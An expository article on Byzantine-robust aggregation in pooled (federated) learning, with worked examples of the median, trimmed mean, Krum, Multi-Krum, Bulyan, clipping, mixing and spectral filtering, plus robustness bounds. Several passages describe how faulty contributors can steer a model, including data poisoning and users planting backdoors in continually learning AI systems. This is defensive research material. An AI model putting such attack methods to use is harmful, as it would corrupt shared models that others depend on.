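# Byzantine-robust aggregation and the cost of vetting contributions to pooled learning

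## Pooled learning and the problem of faulty contributors

Pooled learning trains one machine-learning model with the work of many separate machines. Each machine learns from its own data and reports what it learned to a central computer, the server, which combines the reports into an improved model that all the machines then use. Byzantine-robust aggregation is the study of how to combine the reports when some of them are wrong and nobody knows which. In computer science, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything, whether through a defect or through malice. Existing methods limit the harm, but they take extra time, add network traffic, reduce accuracy, or discard good contributions along with the bad.

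### The training loop

A model of this kind is a list of d adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a large language model, d is in the billions. A loss function measures how badly the model does on given data. The gradient of the loss is a vector of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding parameter increases. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters therefore lowers the loss. Most training consists of repeating this step many times, each time with a gradient estimated from a small random sample of data.

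Pooling divides the work of estimation among n contributors, each holding m data points. A contributor may be a phone, a hospital, a processor in a data centre or a running copy of an AI system. One round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters x to every contributor.
2. Each contributor computes an update from its own data. In the simplest case the update is a gradient.
3. The server turns the n updates V₁, …, Vₙ into one vector by an aggregation rule F, ordinarily the mean.
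4. The server sets the new parameters to x − γ·F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where γ is a small step size, and the next round begins.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term federated learning for pooled learning in which the raw data never leave the contributor's device. They designed it for phones, which hold private photographs and typed messages. Because phones have slow connections, each phone took many training steps before reporting, and the server averaged the resulting models. This cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Averaging depends on the models sharing a starting point. When the researchers trained two digit-recognition models on 600 images each from different random starting parameters, the averaged model performed badly. When the two models started from the same parameters,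 the averaged model performed better on the full training set than either of them.

The method now works at a much larger scale and among strangers. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report training a language model of 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections in a run that anyone could join. Each participant needed at least eight high-end processors, took 30 training steps between reports and compressed each report more than 146-fold. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent, though it dates from 2023 and the strongest models of 2026 are far ahead of both. *Agora* (2026) describes a smaller open run, for a model of 8.6 billion parameters, in which 330 contributor machines took part over 40 days, most with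 consumer graphics cards.

### Why pooling attracts

Pooling reduces statistical error. Suppose that all contributors draw their data independently from the same source, so that each honest update equals the true gradient plus a random error of typical size σ. Averaging the updates of n contributors partly cancels these errors, so the mean has variance σ²/n and a typical error of σ/√n. A hundred contributors cut the error to a tenth, and four hundred to a twentieth. If each contributor holds m data points, σ falls as 1/√m, so the overall error scales as 1/√(nm). Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, call this the usual scaling with the total number of data points. The pool does about as well as one machine that holds all the data.

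Averaging reduces contributors' errors only if those errors are independent, because it does not reduce an error that all contributors share. Adding contributors also brings diminishing returns, which is why McMahan and colleagues selected only a fraction of the devices in each round.

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, argued that digital computation has an advantage over brains because many machines can run the same model. Thousands of identical agents can study thousands of different datasets and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights (the model's parameters), while people have to teach one another slowly. In the abstract of his June 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* for the University of Bristol, he put the advantage in sharing information at a factor of millions.

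The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extends the idea from training to learning on the job. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, imagines billions of human-like intelligences that can "copy and merge all their learnings", and relays the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents might go out, do jobs and bring what they learned back to a central model. Zvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes an earlier statement in which Patel thought that combining the experience of all deployed copies could bring about an intelligence explosion with no further progress in algorithms. But he expects that the first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would often see something important that all the others had missed.

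The gain these two men describe differs from the gain in the formula. In the formula, everybody estimates the same quantity and pooling removes noise. Copies that have done different jobs have learned different things, and pooling them adds coverage, which need not follow a square-root law at all. It is also less well established. Averaging gradients within one training run is routine. Merging months of separate experience is harder, and Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, concedes that folding many separately updated versions back into the main model may be a tougher technical problem than updating a single user's version. (Agents can also share lessons written in words or code, which need no averaging.)

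### Why the plain mean fails

Suppose a model has two parameters and five contributors. Four are honest and send (1.0, 0.9), (1.1, 1.0), (0.9, 1.1) and (1.0, 1.0), which have a mean of (1.0, 1.0). The fifth is faulty and sends (−50, 40), which moves the mean to (−9.2, 8.8).

With a step size of 0.1, the four honest updates alone would have lowered each parameter by 0.1. With the fifth included, the first parameter moves about nine times as far in the wrong direction, rising by 0.92, and the second falls by 0.88. All five contributors receive these parameters and compute their next updates from them.

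Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a faulty contributor that knows the other updates can make the mean equal any vector U it chooses. It multiplies U by n, the number of contributors, subtracts the sum of the other updates and sends the result. To move the mean of the five to (3, −2), for example, the fifth contributor sends (15, −10) minus (4, 4), which is (11, −14). The proof covers every fixed weighted sum whose weights are all nonzero, so weighting some contributors more heavily than others is no defence. A bigger pool doesn't prevent the attack either, because the faulty contributor can send larger numbers.

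An obvious repair is to limit the length of each update. Lidin and colleagues did this in their open run, scaling each submission relative to the median length so that no participant could dominate. A limit makes a lone faulty contributor nearly harmless in a large pool, but a group can still shift the mean. Let f be the number of faulty contributors and α = f/n their share. If each of them sends an update displaced from the honest mean by the same distance B in the same direction, the overall mean moves by αB. When α is 1 percent, the shift is B/100 whether the pool has a hundred contributors or a million, so enlarging the pool reduces the random error but not the shift. Yin and colleagues point out that such moderate values are hard to detect and that even a small number of machines sending them can do significant harm.

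### Byzantine and honest contributors

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which several generals have surrounded an enemy city and must agree on a plan by messenger. Some are traitors, who "may do anything they wish". All loyal generals must arrive at the same plan, and a small number of traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can meet both requirements only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, because a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. Lamport chose the generals' nationality to avoid offending anyone.

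Pooled learning usually has to meet only the second of these requirements. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server that receives input from every contributor and sends everyone the same parameters, so the contributors need not negotiate a common plan and the two-thirds threshold does not apply directly. The 1982 solution for the second requirement was to combine the reports by a robust method, such as a majority vote.

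A Byzantine contributor is one that may send any vector. Researchers usually also assume that it knows the aggregation rule and everyone else's updates, and that it can coordinate with other Byzantine contributors. All other contributors are called honest, though their updates still contain sampling error and may look odd because the underlying data are unusual.

### Where faults come from

Some faults come from hardware, as in silent data corruption, where a processor miscalculates without raising an alarm. Meta (2025) reports that this now occurs at about one fault per thousand devices. In training, the machines exchange the corrupted gradients as if they were correct, and the effect can take weeks or months to notice. At that rate, a run on 16,000 processors, roughly the number used to train Meta's Llama 3 405B model, would include about 16 defective ones. A pool of 1,000 would have about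 a 63 percent chance of containing at least one, and that chance approaches certainty as the pool grows, even though the expected share of defective processors stays the same.

The severity of such faults varies widely. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and ran each beside a healthy one on identical work. On twelve of the fifteen, the error in the gradient never exceeded 2 percent of the gradient's length, and the worst machine reached about 5 percent, which is far less extreme than (−50, 40). Over many steps, though, the parameters drifted away from the correct ones, and on some machines the loss jumped during later fine-tuning, in a few cases ruining the model. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately flipped bits in two small language models. The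 faults with the largest effect on the final loss were in the calculation that determines which parts of a text the model attends to, and they hardly disturbed the loss when they occurred, so watching the loss curve for sudden jumps would have missed them.

Contributors can go wrong because of corrupted local data as well as hardware failures, software failures and malice, according to *ByzFL*, which describes a software library for testing defences (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025). A hospital with mislabelled scans may run every program correctly and still send a harmful update. An attacker who can alter the data does not need to touch the machine, because poisoned data produce a malicious gradient by themselves. Attacks through the data and attacks through the machine look alike from the server's side, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026)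 cites work suggesting that they are equivalent.

Contributors can also manipulate pooled learning deliberately. An open training run admits people nobody has checked, and a run that pays them, as the one behind Covenant-72B did, gives them a reason to cheat even if they don't want to harm the model. A participant could copy someone else's update and collect the reward without training anything, and Lidin and colleagues built a check against this. Systems that learn from their users would be open to manipulation by those users. Patel asks how a developer that merges what its AI learned from many people could stop some of them from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. He knows of little research on keeping a model safe while its weights change constantly.

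The main attraction of the Byzantine definition is that it covers all of these causes, so nobody has to list in advance the ways a chip can fail or a person can cheat. But protection against a coordinated, fully informed adversary may be more than a pool of one company's own processors needs, and the company still bears the overhead.

### What vetting can cost

Vetting is any step that decides whether, or how strongly, a contribution enters the pool. The server can replace the mean with a rule that limits the influence of extreme values, test each update on data it trusts, or have another machine repeat the calculation. Each method can lower accuracy even when every contributor is honest, because it may ignore or discount sound information. Each also takes computation. Xia and colleagues designed a protection against silent hardware errors that repeats only the most vulnerable calculations.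 It added between 1.65 and 6.76 percent to running time, and repeating every calculation would add far more. Checking also takes communication, because the checker needs the update and often the data behind it.

The last drawback of vetting is that it can discard knowledge. Suppose the contributor who sent (−50, 40) had made no mistake, but had met a kind of case that the other four had never seen. A rule that drops outliers would discard what that contributor had learned from it, which the pool did not already contain. In Hinton's picture, the copies are worth pooling because they have learned different things, but difference from the others is also the most readily available sign of a fault.

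Some of these costs grow in proportion to the pool, and others grow faster. A contributor that double-checks its own arithmetic spends the same share of its time on this whatever the size of the pool. A server that compares every update with every other makes 4,950 comparisons for 100 contributors and nearly 50 million for 10,000. This hundredfold increase in contributors takes about ten thousand times the work and cuts the random error by a factor of ten. How large a pool is worth having depends on which of the four costs grow with n, and how fast.

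## How robust aggregation rules work

A robust aggregation rule replaces the mean and limits how far any f of the n updates can move the result. The server does not need to identify the Byzantine contributors. Every rule described below requires f < n/2, and some require a larger honest majority.

In the earlier pool of five, A sent (1.0, 0.9), B (1.1, 1.0), C (0.9, 1.1) and D (1.0, 1.0). The mean of these four honest contributions was (1.0, 1.0). The faulty contributor E sent (−50, 40), which moved the plain mean to (−9.2, 8.8).

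### The median and the trimmed mean

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values it received for each parameter and keeps the middle one, or the average of the two middle ones if n is even. The five sorted values for the first parameter are −50, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and those for the second are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 40, so the median is (1.0, 1.0). E could have sent −50 million without changing the result. As long as f < n/2, the middle value is either honest or lies between two honest values.

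The median uses the size of only the middle value, so it loses much of the averaging that makes pooling worthwhile. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean keeps more of it. For each parameter, the server removes the f largest and the f smallest values and averages the n − 2f that remain. With f = 1, the first parameter loses −50 and 1.1, which leaves (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0)/3 ≈ 0.97. The second loses 0.9 and 40, which leaves (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1)/3 ≈ 1.03. The server has to trim both ends because it has no way to determine in advance whether the faulty value is too high or too low. It therefore removes an honest value along with each faulty one (B's for the first parameter and A's for the second), which makes the output (0.97, 1.03) slightly off.

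### Rules that compare whole updates

The geometric median treats each update as a point in d-dimensional space and picks the point y that minimises the sum of its distances to all the updates, ‖y − x₁‖ + … + ‖y − xₙ‖. (The mean minimises the sum of the squared distances, which is why a remote point has so much influence on it.) For the geometric median, each update in effect pulls on y with a force of 1, however far away it is. At D's position, the pulls of A, B, C and E combine to a force of 0.59, which is less than the force of 1 with which D holds the point in place, so the geometric median is (1.0, 1.0). There is no general formula for the geometric median, so the server approximates it in several passes over the updates. The rule works for f < n/2.

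Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which returns one of the updates unchanged. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. The server does the following:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others. The sum is that update's score.
3. It returns the update with the lowest score.

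The original proof requires n > 2f + 2, which five contributors just satisfy when f = 1. Each score then covers two neighbours. The squared distance between D and A, for example, is (1.0 − 1.0)² + (1.0 − 0.9)² = 0.01.

| Contributor | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 (to D) + 0.02 (to B) | 0.03 |
| B | 0.01 (to D) + 0.02 (to A) | 0.03 |
| C | 0.02 (to D) + 0.05 (to A or B) | 0.07 |
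| D | 0.01 (to A) + 0.01 (to B) | 0.02 |
| E | 4,104 (to C) + 4,122 (to D) | 8,226 |

D has the lowest score, so Krum returns (1.0, 1.0).

Krum scores each update only by its distances to its nearest neighbours, because a score that counted the distances to all other updates would tolerate only one Byzantine contributor. With two or more, some could send remote updates that make another's update look central. Krum can still return a Byzantine update, but only if its score is no higher than that of any honest update, which requires it to lie close to honest ones.

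Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the right direction if honest updates are accurate enough. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) restates this condition as a ratio between the noise in honest updates and the length of the true gradient. For the pool of five, the gradient must be at least 4.2 times as long as the typical error of one honest update. For 100 contributors of whom 10 are Byzantine, it must be at least about 21 times as long. This demanding requirement gets harder to meet late in training, when the gradient shrinks but the noise does not.

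Krum also wastes the work of n − 1 contributors. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 3 it averages D, A and B, which gives (1.03, 0.97), and with m = 4 it adds C and recovers the honest mean exactly. In the version that most recent work analyses, each score covers the n − f nearest updates, counting the update itself, and the rule needs only n > 2f and m ≤ n − f. González and colleagues include Multi-Krum in their software library, and practitioners usually choose this form of Krum.

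Both rules use total distance, and in a model with millions of parameters an update can be close to the others overall while being badly wrong in one parameter. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault designed Bulyan in 2018 to prevent this. The server first applies Krum repeatedly, each time setting the chosen update aside and running Krum on the rest, until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f values closest to the median of the selected updates. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it cannot run on the pool of five. With seven contributors and f = 1, it would select five updates and average three values for each parameter. Bulyan resists concentrated faults, but the Byzantine share must stay below a quarter, while the median allows almost half.

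Working parameter by parameter has a further advantage when faults are spread across contributors. Suppose each of five updates arrives with one garbled number, each in a different position. Every update then contains an error, but at least four of the five values for each parameter are correct. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) studies such faults and proves that any rule that returns one of its inputs, as Krum does, fails against them. The coordinate-wise median still has a majority of correct values for every parameter.

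The trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan all need f as an input, which in practice the server has to guess. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses rules that run on such an estimate. An estimate that is too low removes the protection, and one that is too high discards honest contributions. For example, in the pool of five, the trimmed mean with f = 0 trims nothing and gives the plain mean, while with f = 2 it trims four of the five values and gives the median.

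### Centered clipping

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed a rule that rejects nobody. The server starts from a guess v at the honest mean, for which the previous round's result can serve, and a clipping radius τ. It computes how far each update lies from v, shortens every difference longer than τ to length τ, and adds the average of the differences to v:

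F(x₁, …, xₙ) = v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

Suppose v = (0.9, 1.0) and τ = 0.2. The four honest updates lie within 0.2 of v, so their differences from v, (0.1, −0.1), (0.2, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0), stay as they are. E's difference, (−50.9, 39), has length 64, and clipping shrinks it to (−0.16, 0.12). The five differences average (0.05, 0.02), and adding this average to v gives the output, (0.95, 1.02).

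A single contributor can move the output by at most τ/n, here 0.04, and a group of f can move it by at most ατ. The clipping formula does not contain f, but the server has to choose τ. A small τ also clips honest updates and slows learning if v is far from the right answer, while a large τ lets Byzantine contributors move the output further. The Covenant-72B run limits update length on a similar principle, but measures length from zero rather than from a guess at the right answer.

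### The robustness coefficient

All of these rules do well on one easy example. To compare them in general, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the robustness coefficient κ. A rule F has coefficient κ if, for any n updates and any set S containing n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean of the updates in S and the sum runs over the same updates. If S is the set of honest contributors, the left side is the squared error of the rule, that is, the squared distance from its output to the honest mean. The right side is κ times the spread of the honest updates, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. So the rule may be wrong only in proportion to how much honest contributors disagree. If they agree perfectly, it must return exactly what they sent. The inequality has to hold for every choice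 of S because the server does not know which choice is the honest one.

In the pool of five, the honest spread is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0)/4 = 0.01. The trimmed mean's squared error is about 0.0022, or 0.22 times the spread. The plain mean's squared error is 165, or about 16,500 times the spread, and a more extreme fault would raise it without limit, so the plain mean has no finite κ. Because κ describes the worst possible input, and E's crude fault is far from the worst, 0.22 is not the trimmed mean's κ. κ matters for training because the error that remains after many rounds is at most proportional to it.

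No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues prove this using updates with a single parameter. In an example with f = 10, 90 of 100 contributors send 0 and 10 send 1. If the ten who sent 1 are Byzantine, all honest contributors agree on 0, their spread is zero, and the rule must return 0. If those ten are honest and ten of those who sent 0 are Byzantine, the server receives the same 100 numbers and returns 0 again, although the honest mean is now 10/90 ≈ 0.111. The squared error is 0.0123, the honest spread is 0.0988, and the ratio is 0.125, which equals 10/(100 − 20). In the second case, the rule ignores ten honest contributors who had found something the others had not, and no other rule could avoid this.

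The limit rises steeply as the honest majority shrinks. With 100 contributors, it is 0.125 if 10 are Byzantine, 2 if 40 are, and 24.5 if 49 are. No guarantee is possible when half the contributors are Byzantine (f = n/2), so the breakdown point of any rule is at most one half.

The table lists upper bounds on κ for several rules, with ten Byzantine contributors in a pool of 100 and in a pool of 1,000. In the table, r stands for f/(n − 2f). The bounds for the trimmed mean and the two medians come from Allouah and colleagues, and those for Krum and Multi-Krum come from a 2026 paper by Bareilles and colleagues.

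| Rule | Upper bound on κ | n = 100, f = 10 | n = 1,000, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 5.06 | 4.08 |
| Krum | 5.83(1 + r) | 6.56 | 5.89 |
| Multi-Krum with m = n − f | see below | 2.62 | 1.33 |
| Limit for any rule | r | 0.125 | 0.01 |

The trimmed mean's bound shrinks as the Byzantine share falls, while the bounds for Krum and the medians barely change. This reflects a real weakness in those rules, not just loose proofs. If 50 honest contributors send −1 and 50 send +1, their mean is 0. One Byzantine contributor who also sends +1 turns the tie into a majority, and the median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1. The trimmed mean removes one value from each end and returns 1/99, or about 0.01. When honest contributors split into groups that send different updates, a rule that favors the most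 typical update can return a result far from the honest mean, even if very few contributors are Byzantine.

### The proof for Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum was in wide use long before anyone had bounded its κ. Blanchard and colleagues proved a guarantee in 2017 for a slower version that runs Krum afresh after each selection, and left the one-pass version as an open problem. Bareilles and colleagues proved that the one-pass version is robust whenever n > 2f. They define κ* as the smallest κ for which a rule satisfies the inequality, and for m = n − f they show that it is at most

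((n − f)/(n − 2f)) · (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))²

They also constructed an input on which Multi-Krum does badly, proving that its κ* is at least 4f/(n − 2f) when n > 3f, four times the lower bound that holds for any rule.

For 100 contributors with 10 Byzantine, Multi-Krum's coefficient κ lies between 0.5 and 2.62, and Krum's, by the same paper's bounds, lies between 1.20 and 6.56. Multi-Krum has the better guarantee, but because the ranges overlap, the bounds don't prove that its worst case is better. Multi-Krum's upper bound is also loose when f is small. With no Byzantine contributors and m = n, Multi-Krum is the mean of the honest updates and makes no error, yet the formula gives 1. It is therefore still unknown whether Multi-Krum's κ falls towards zero with the Byzantine share, as the trimmed mean's does. The guarantee also depends on m, and when f is small it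 is better than Krum's only if the server averages more than about 17 percent of the updates.

Bareilles and colleagues say they give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, which is true when robustness is measured by κ. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already bounded the error of a close variant relative to the largest distance between any two honest updates. That bound is weaker because one unusual honest contributor can increase this distance.

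### Mixing updates before aggregation

The permitted error is κ times the spread of the honest updates, so a server can also reduce it by making the updates more alike before applying a rule. This helps most when honest updates differ because contributors hold different kinds of data.

One way to do this is bucketing, introduced in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020). The server shuffles the updates at random, divides them into buckets of s updates, averages each bucket, and passes the averages to a rule such as the median. Suppose s = 2 and the shuffle pairs A with C and B with E, leaving D alone. The bucket averages are (0.95, 1.0), (−24.45, 20.5) and (1.0, 1.0), and their coordinate-wise median is (0.95, 1.0).

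Averaging honest updates in buckets of s divides their variance by s. But one Byzantine update corrupts the average of its whole bucket, so the faulty share can also rise by a factor of s. With 100 contributors, 10 of them Byzantine, buckets of four produce 25 averages, of which up to 10 are faulty, and the median can tolerate that. With buckets of five, up to 10 of the 20 averages are faulty, and no rule can tolerate half of its inputs being faulty.

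*Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which avoids the random shuffle. The server replaces every update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a rule to the n averages. In the pool of five, the four updates nearest to each of A, B, C and D are A, B, C and D, so all four become (1.0, 1.0). E's nearest four are E, C, D and A, so E's update becomes (−11.8, 10.8). The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all return (1.0, 1.0) for these averages.

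Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1). This bound guarantees an improvement only when the Byzantine share is small. For Krum with 10 Byzantine contributors among 1,000, mixing lowers the bound from 5.89 to 0.56. With 10 among 100, the bound is 6.72 with mixing and 6.56 without it.

Their experiments show a benefit beyond that range. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits and tried five attacks. The 17 contributors, 4 of them Byzantine, held very different data. Without faults, the model reached 98 percent accuracy. Under the most damaging attack, Krum alone scored 10 percent, no better than guessing. It scored 36 percent with bucketing and 70 percent with nearest-neighbour mixing. The geometric median alone scored 58 percent, but bucketing lowered this to 40 percent, while nearest-neighbour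 mixing raised it to 75 percent. Five attacks cannot establish the worst case, but these results show that bucketing's random shuffle is a fragile protection in a small pool.

### Where the output must lie

Another way to define robustness is to require that the rule's output always lie within a region determined only by the honest updates. The strictest common choice is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all honest updates. It suits sensors and robots that have to agree on a position in two or three dimensions. But for a model with d parameters, this guarantee requires n > (d + 1)f, so a model with a billion parameters would need more than a billion contributors to withstand a single Byzantine one.

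In *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) replace the hull with the minimum enclosing ball, the smallest ball that contains every honest update. In the pool of five, this ball is centred at (0.98, 1.02) with a radius of 0.12. All the robust rules computed above produce outputs inside it, while the plain mean is almost 13 away from its centre.

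Requiring the output to lie in the exact ball is still too strict in high dimensions. Even with only three parameters and four Byzantine contributors, Cambus and colleagues show that a pool of 13 is too small for any rule to guarantee it. They therefore allow the output to lie up to c times the radius from the centre, and prove that for n > 2f a rule exists with c below √2 (about 1.41), whatever the number of parameters. The rule computes the enclosing ball for every set of n − f updates and outputs the point that lies least far outside these balls, relative to their radii. One of the sets must contain only honest updates, so a point near all the balls is near that set's ball. The drawback is the number of sets, which is about 17 trillion for 100 contributors and f = 10.

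Faster rules satisfy looser versions of this bound. In the paper, the geometric median has a c of 2(n − f)/(n − 2f), which is 2.25 for the same pool. Minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − f updates that lie closest together, has a c of 1 + 2f/(n − f), or 1.22, though searching for the tightest group is also very slow. This kind of bound is easy to interpret because the output is never more than (c + 1) radii from the honest mean. But the radius depends on the most extreme honest update, whereas κ uses the average spread, so a single honest hospital with an unusual update increases the radius a great deal and the spread only slightly.

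### Why many parameters make the problem harder

The median and the trimmed mean keep each parameter within the range of the honest values. Together, these ranges form a box around the honest updates, and its corners can lie outside a ball that contains those updates. Cambus and colleagues show that a point in the box can be as far from the ball's centre as √d times its radius, where d is the number of parameters. This factor is about 1.4 for two parameters and about 32,000 for a billion.

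Small errors add up across parameters. Suppose honest values for each parameter typically vary by σ, and Byzantine contributors shift the median of each by 0.1σ, which is too small to notice in any single parameter. In a model with d parameters, the total shift has length 0.1σ√d, or 100σ for a million parameters.

The error these coefficients permit increases with d, even though d does not appear in the table, because the honest spread on the right-hand side of the inequality is a sum over all parameters and grows to dσ². Karimireddy and colleagues had a factor of d in their bound for the median with bucketing, and suspected that it came from how they measured the noise. Allouah and colleagues removed this factor from the median's κ by proving the inequality for each parameter separately and adding the results.

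Rules that compare whole updates, such as Krum, have the same difficulty. With a million parameters, noise alone typically puts two honest updates about 1,414σ apart. Shifting one of them a further 100σ in some direction raises that distance to 1,418σ, an increase of a quarter of a percent, which Krum can hardly detect.

Robust statistics offers a way out, which Yin and colleagues trace to work published in 2016 by Diakonikolas and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues. To move the mean far, Byzantine updates have to be displaced in a common direction. Along that one direction, honest updates vary by only about σ, so updates displaced by 100σ stand out clearly. Spectral filtering finds the direction:

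1. The server computes the covariance matrix of the updates, which describes how much they vary in every direction, and finds the direction of greatest variance.
2. If the variance there is no greater than honest updates would produce, the server returns the mean.
3. Otherwise it removes the updates that lie farthest out along that direction, or gives them less weight, and starts again.

A filter that limits the variance of the updates also limits how far corrupted updates can shift their mean. If a share α of the updates is displaced by a distance B in one direction, the variance in that direction rises by roughly αB². A filter that allows an increase of about σ² therefore limits B to about σ/√α, and the shift in the mean, αB, to about √α·σ. When α is 10 percent, the mean can shift by at most about 0.32σ, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

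That result assumes more contributors than parameters, so that the honest variance can be measured in every direction. Real pools have far fewer. With 100 contributors and a million parameters, chance alone makes the variance in some direction about 10,000 times σ², and the filter has to tolerate that much. This raises the limit on the shift to about 32σ, which is still a third of the 100σ of ordinary sampling error in the mean of such a pool, so spectral filtering retains most of its advantage.

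However, Karimireddy and colleagues judged spectral methods infeasible for large models because the covariance matrix has d² entries. When n is much smaller than d, the server can instead find the directions of greatest variance from an n-by-n table of inner products between updates. The library by González and colleagues includes two spectral rules. One of them, smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging, averages the set of n − f updates whose greatest variance in any direction is smallest. It is unclear how much a better estimate of the mean improves the finished model, a doubt that Karimireddy and colleagues raised in *Learning from History*.

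### Faults inside the honest spread

If E had sent (0.9, 0.9) instead of (−50, 40), the trimmed mean would have been (0.97, 0.97) and the plain mean (0.98, 0.98), both slightly too low. Nobody could identify E as faulty from the five updates alone, because an honest contributor with slightly unusual data might have sent the same vector. A Byzantine contributor could even send an exact copy of an honest update, which would give the honest contributor's data double weight.

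Robust rules limit the harm from faulty updates but do not eliminate it. Each guarantee permits an error proportional to the spread of the honest updates, because faulty updates within that spread look the same as honest ones.

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that the remaining harm can build up, because a bias too small to detect in one round can point the same way in every round. They proved that any rule that uses only the current round's gradients leaves an error that further training cannot remove. In their remedy, each contributor sends a running average of its recent gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest one. Honest errors change from round to round and partly cancel in the average, whereas a steady bias does not. If the average keeps 90 percent of its previous value in each round, and the true gradient changes slowly, the random part of an honest update shrinks to about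 23 percent of its former size, so a fault must be correspondingly smaller to stay hidden.

Momentum works only if the same contributors are Byzantine throughout. If different contributors can be Byzantine in each round, a contributor's history doesn't help predict its next update, and the lower bound applies to rules with memory too. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, so that nobody can return under a new name. A training run that admits strangers would have to become less open to do this.

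## The accuracy lost when all contributors draw on the same data

Robust aggregation is easiest when every honest contributor draws its data independently from the same source, because honest updates then differ only by chance and the right answer is the same for everyone. Robust rules still lose accuracy in this case, and part of the loss occurs even when no contributor is faulty.

### The loss when nobody is faulty

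If honest updates are normally distributed around the true value with variance σ², the mean of n updates has variance σ²/n. In a large pool, the median's variance is π/2 times as large, so a server that uses the median needs about 57 percent more contributors for the same precision, or 157 instead of 100. The median's efficiency relative to the mean is therefore 2/π, or about 0.637.

The trimmed mean loses much less accuracy. With bell-shaped noise, trimming a tenth of the values from each end raises its variance by about 6 percent, and trimming a hundredth raises it by 0.4 percent.

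The median's loss is also largely avoidable. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Reduced Median-of-Means Estimator for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Inference*, use the symmetry of the bell curve. Its 30th and 70th percentiles, for example, lie equally far from the centre, so the point halfway between them is a second estimate of the mean. Their rule starts from the median and corrects it using many such pairs. This raises the efficiency to as much as 3/π, or 0.955, so matching the mean's accuracy takes about 5 percent more contributors instead of 57 percent, with about the same amount of computation.

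These figures assume symmetrical noise. If the noise is lopsided, the median differs from the mean however many contributors join. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of values above 1 with density 3/x⁴, which have a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26. The median of a million such values from honest contributors would still be close to 1.26. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, for this reason, training with the median, the geometric median or Krum can miss the best parameters in a pool of any size, even with no Byzantine contributors.

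They also produced the failure in an experiment. Sixteen honest contributors trained a model on handwritten digits, with each class of digit half as common as the one before, and computed each update from a single image. With the median, the geometric median and Krum, the model learned only the two most common classes and reached 75 percent accuracy, equal to those classes' share of the data. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this limit. Using one image per update made the noise extremely lopsided. If each contributor averages over many data points, its noise is closer to a bell curve and the problem shrinks.

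### The best achievable error

Yin and colleagues asked how accurate a pool can be when a share α of its contributors is Byzantine. Each contributor holds m data points, which stay the same throughout training, and computes every gradient from all of them. The error is the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones. For strongly convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, they proved that no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than

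α/√m + 1/√(nm)

The sampling term, 1/√(nm), is the ordinary error of a pool with nm data points, present even without faults. The fault term, α/√m, is the Byzantine share α multiplied by the error of a single contributor, which is of order 1/√m.

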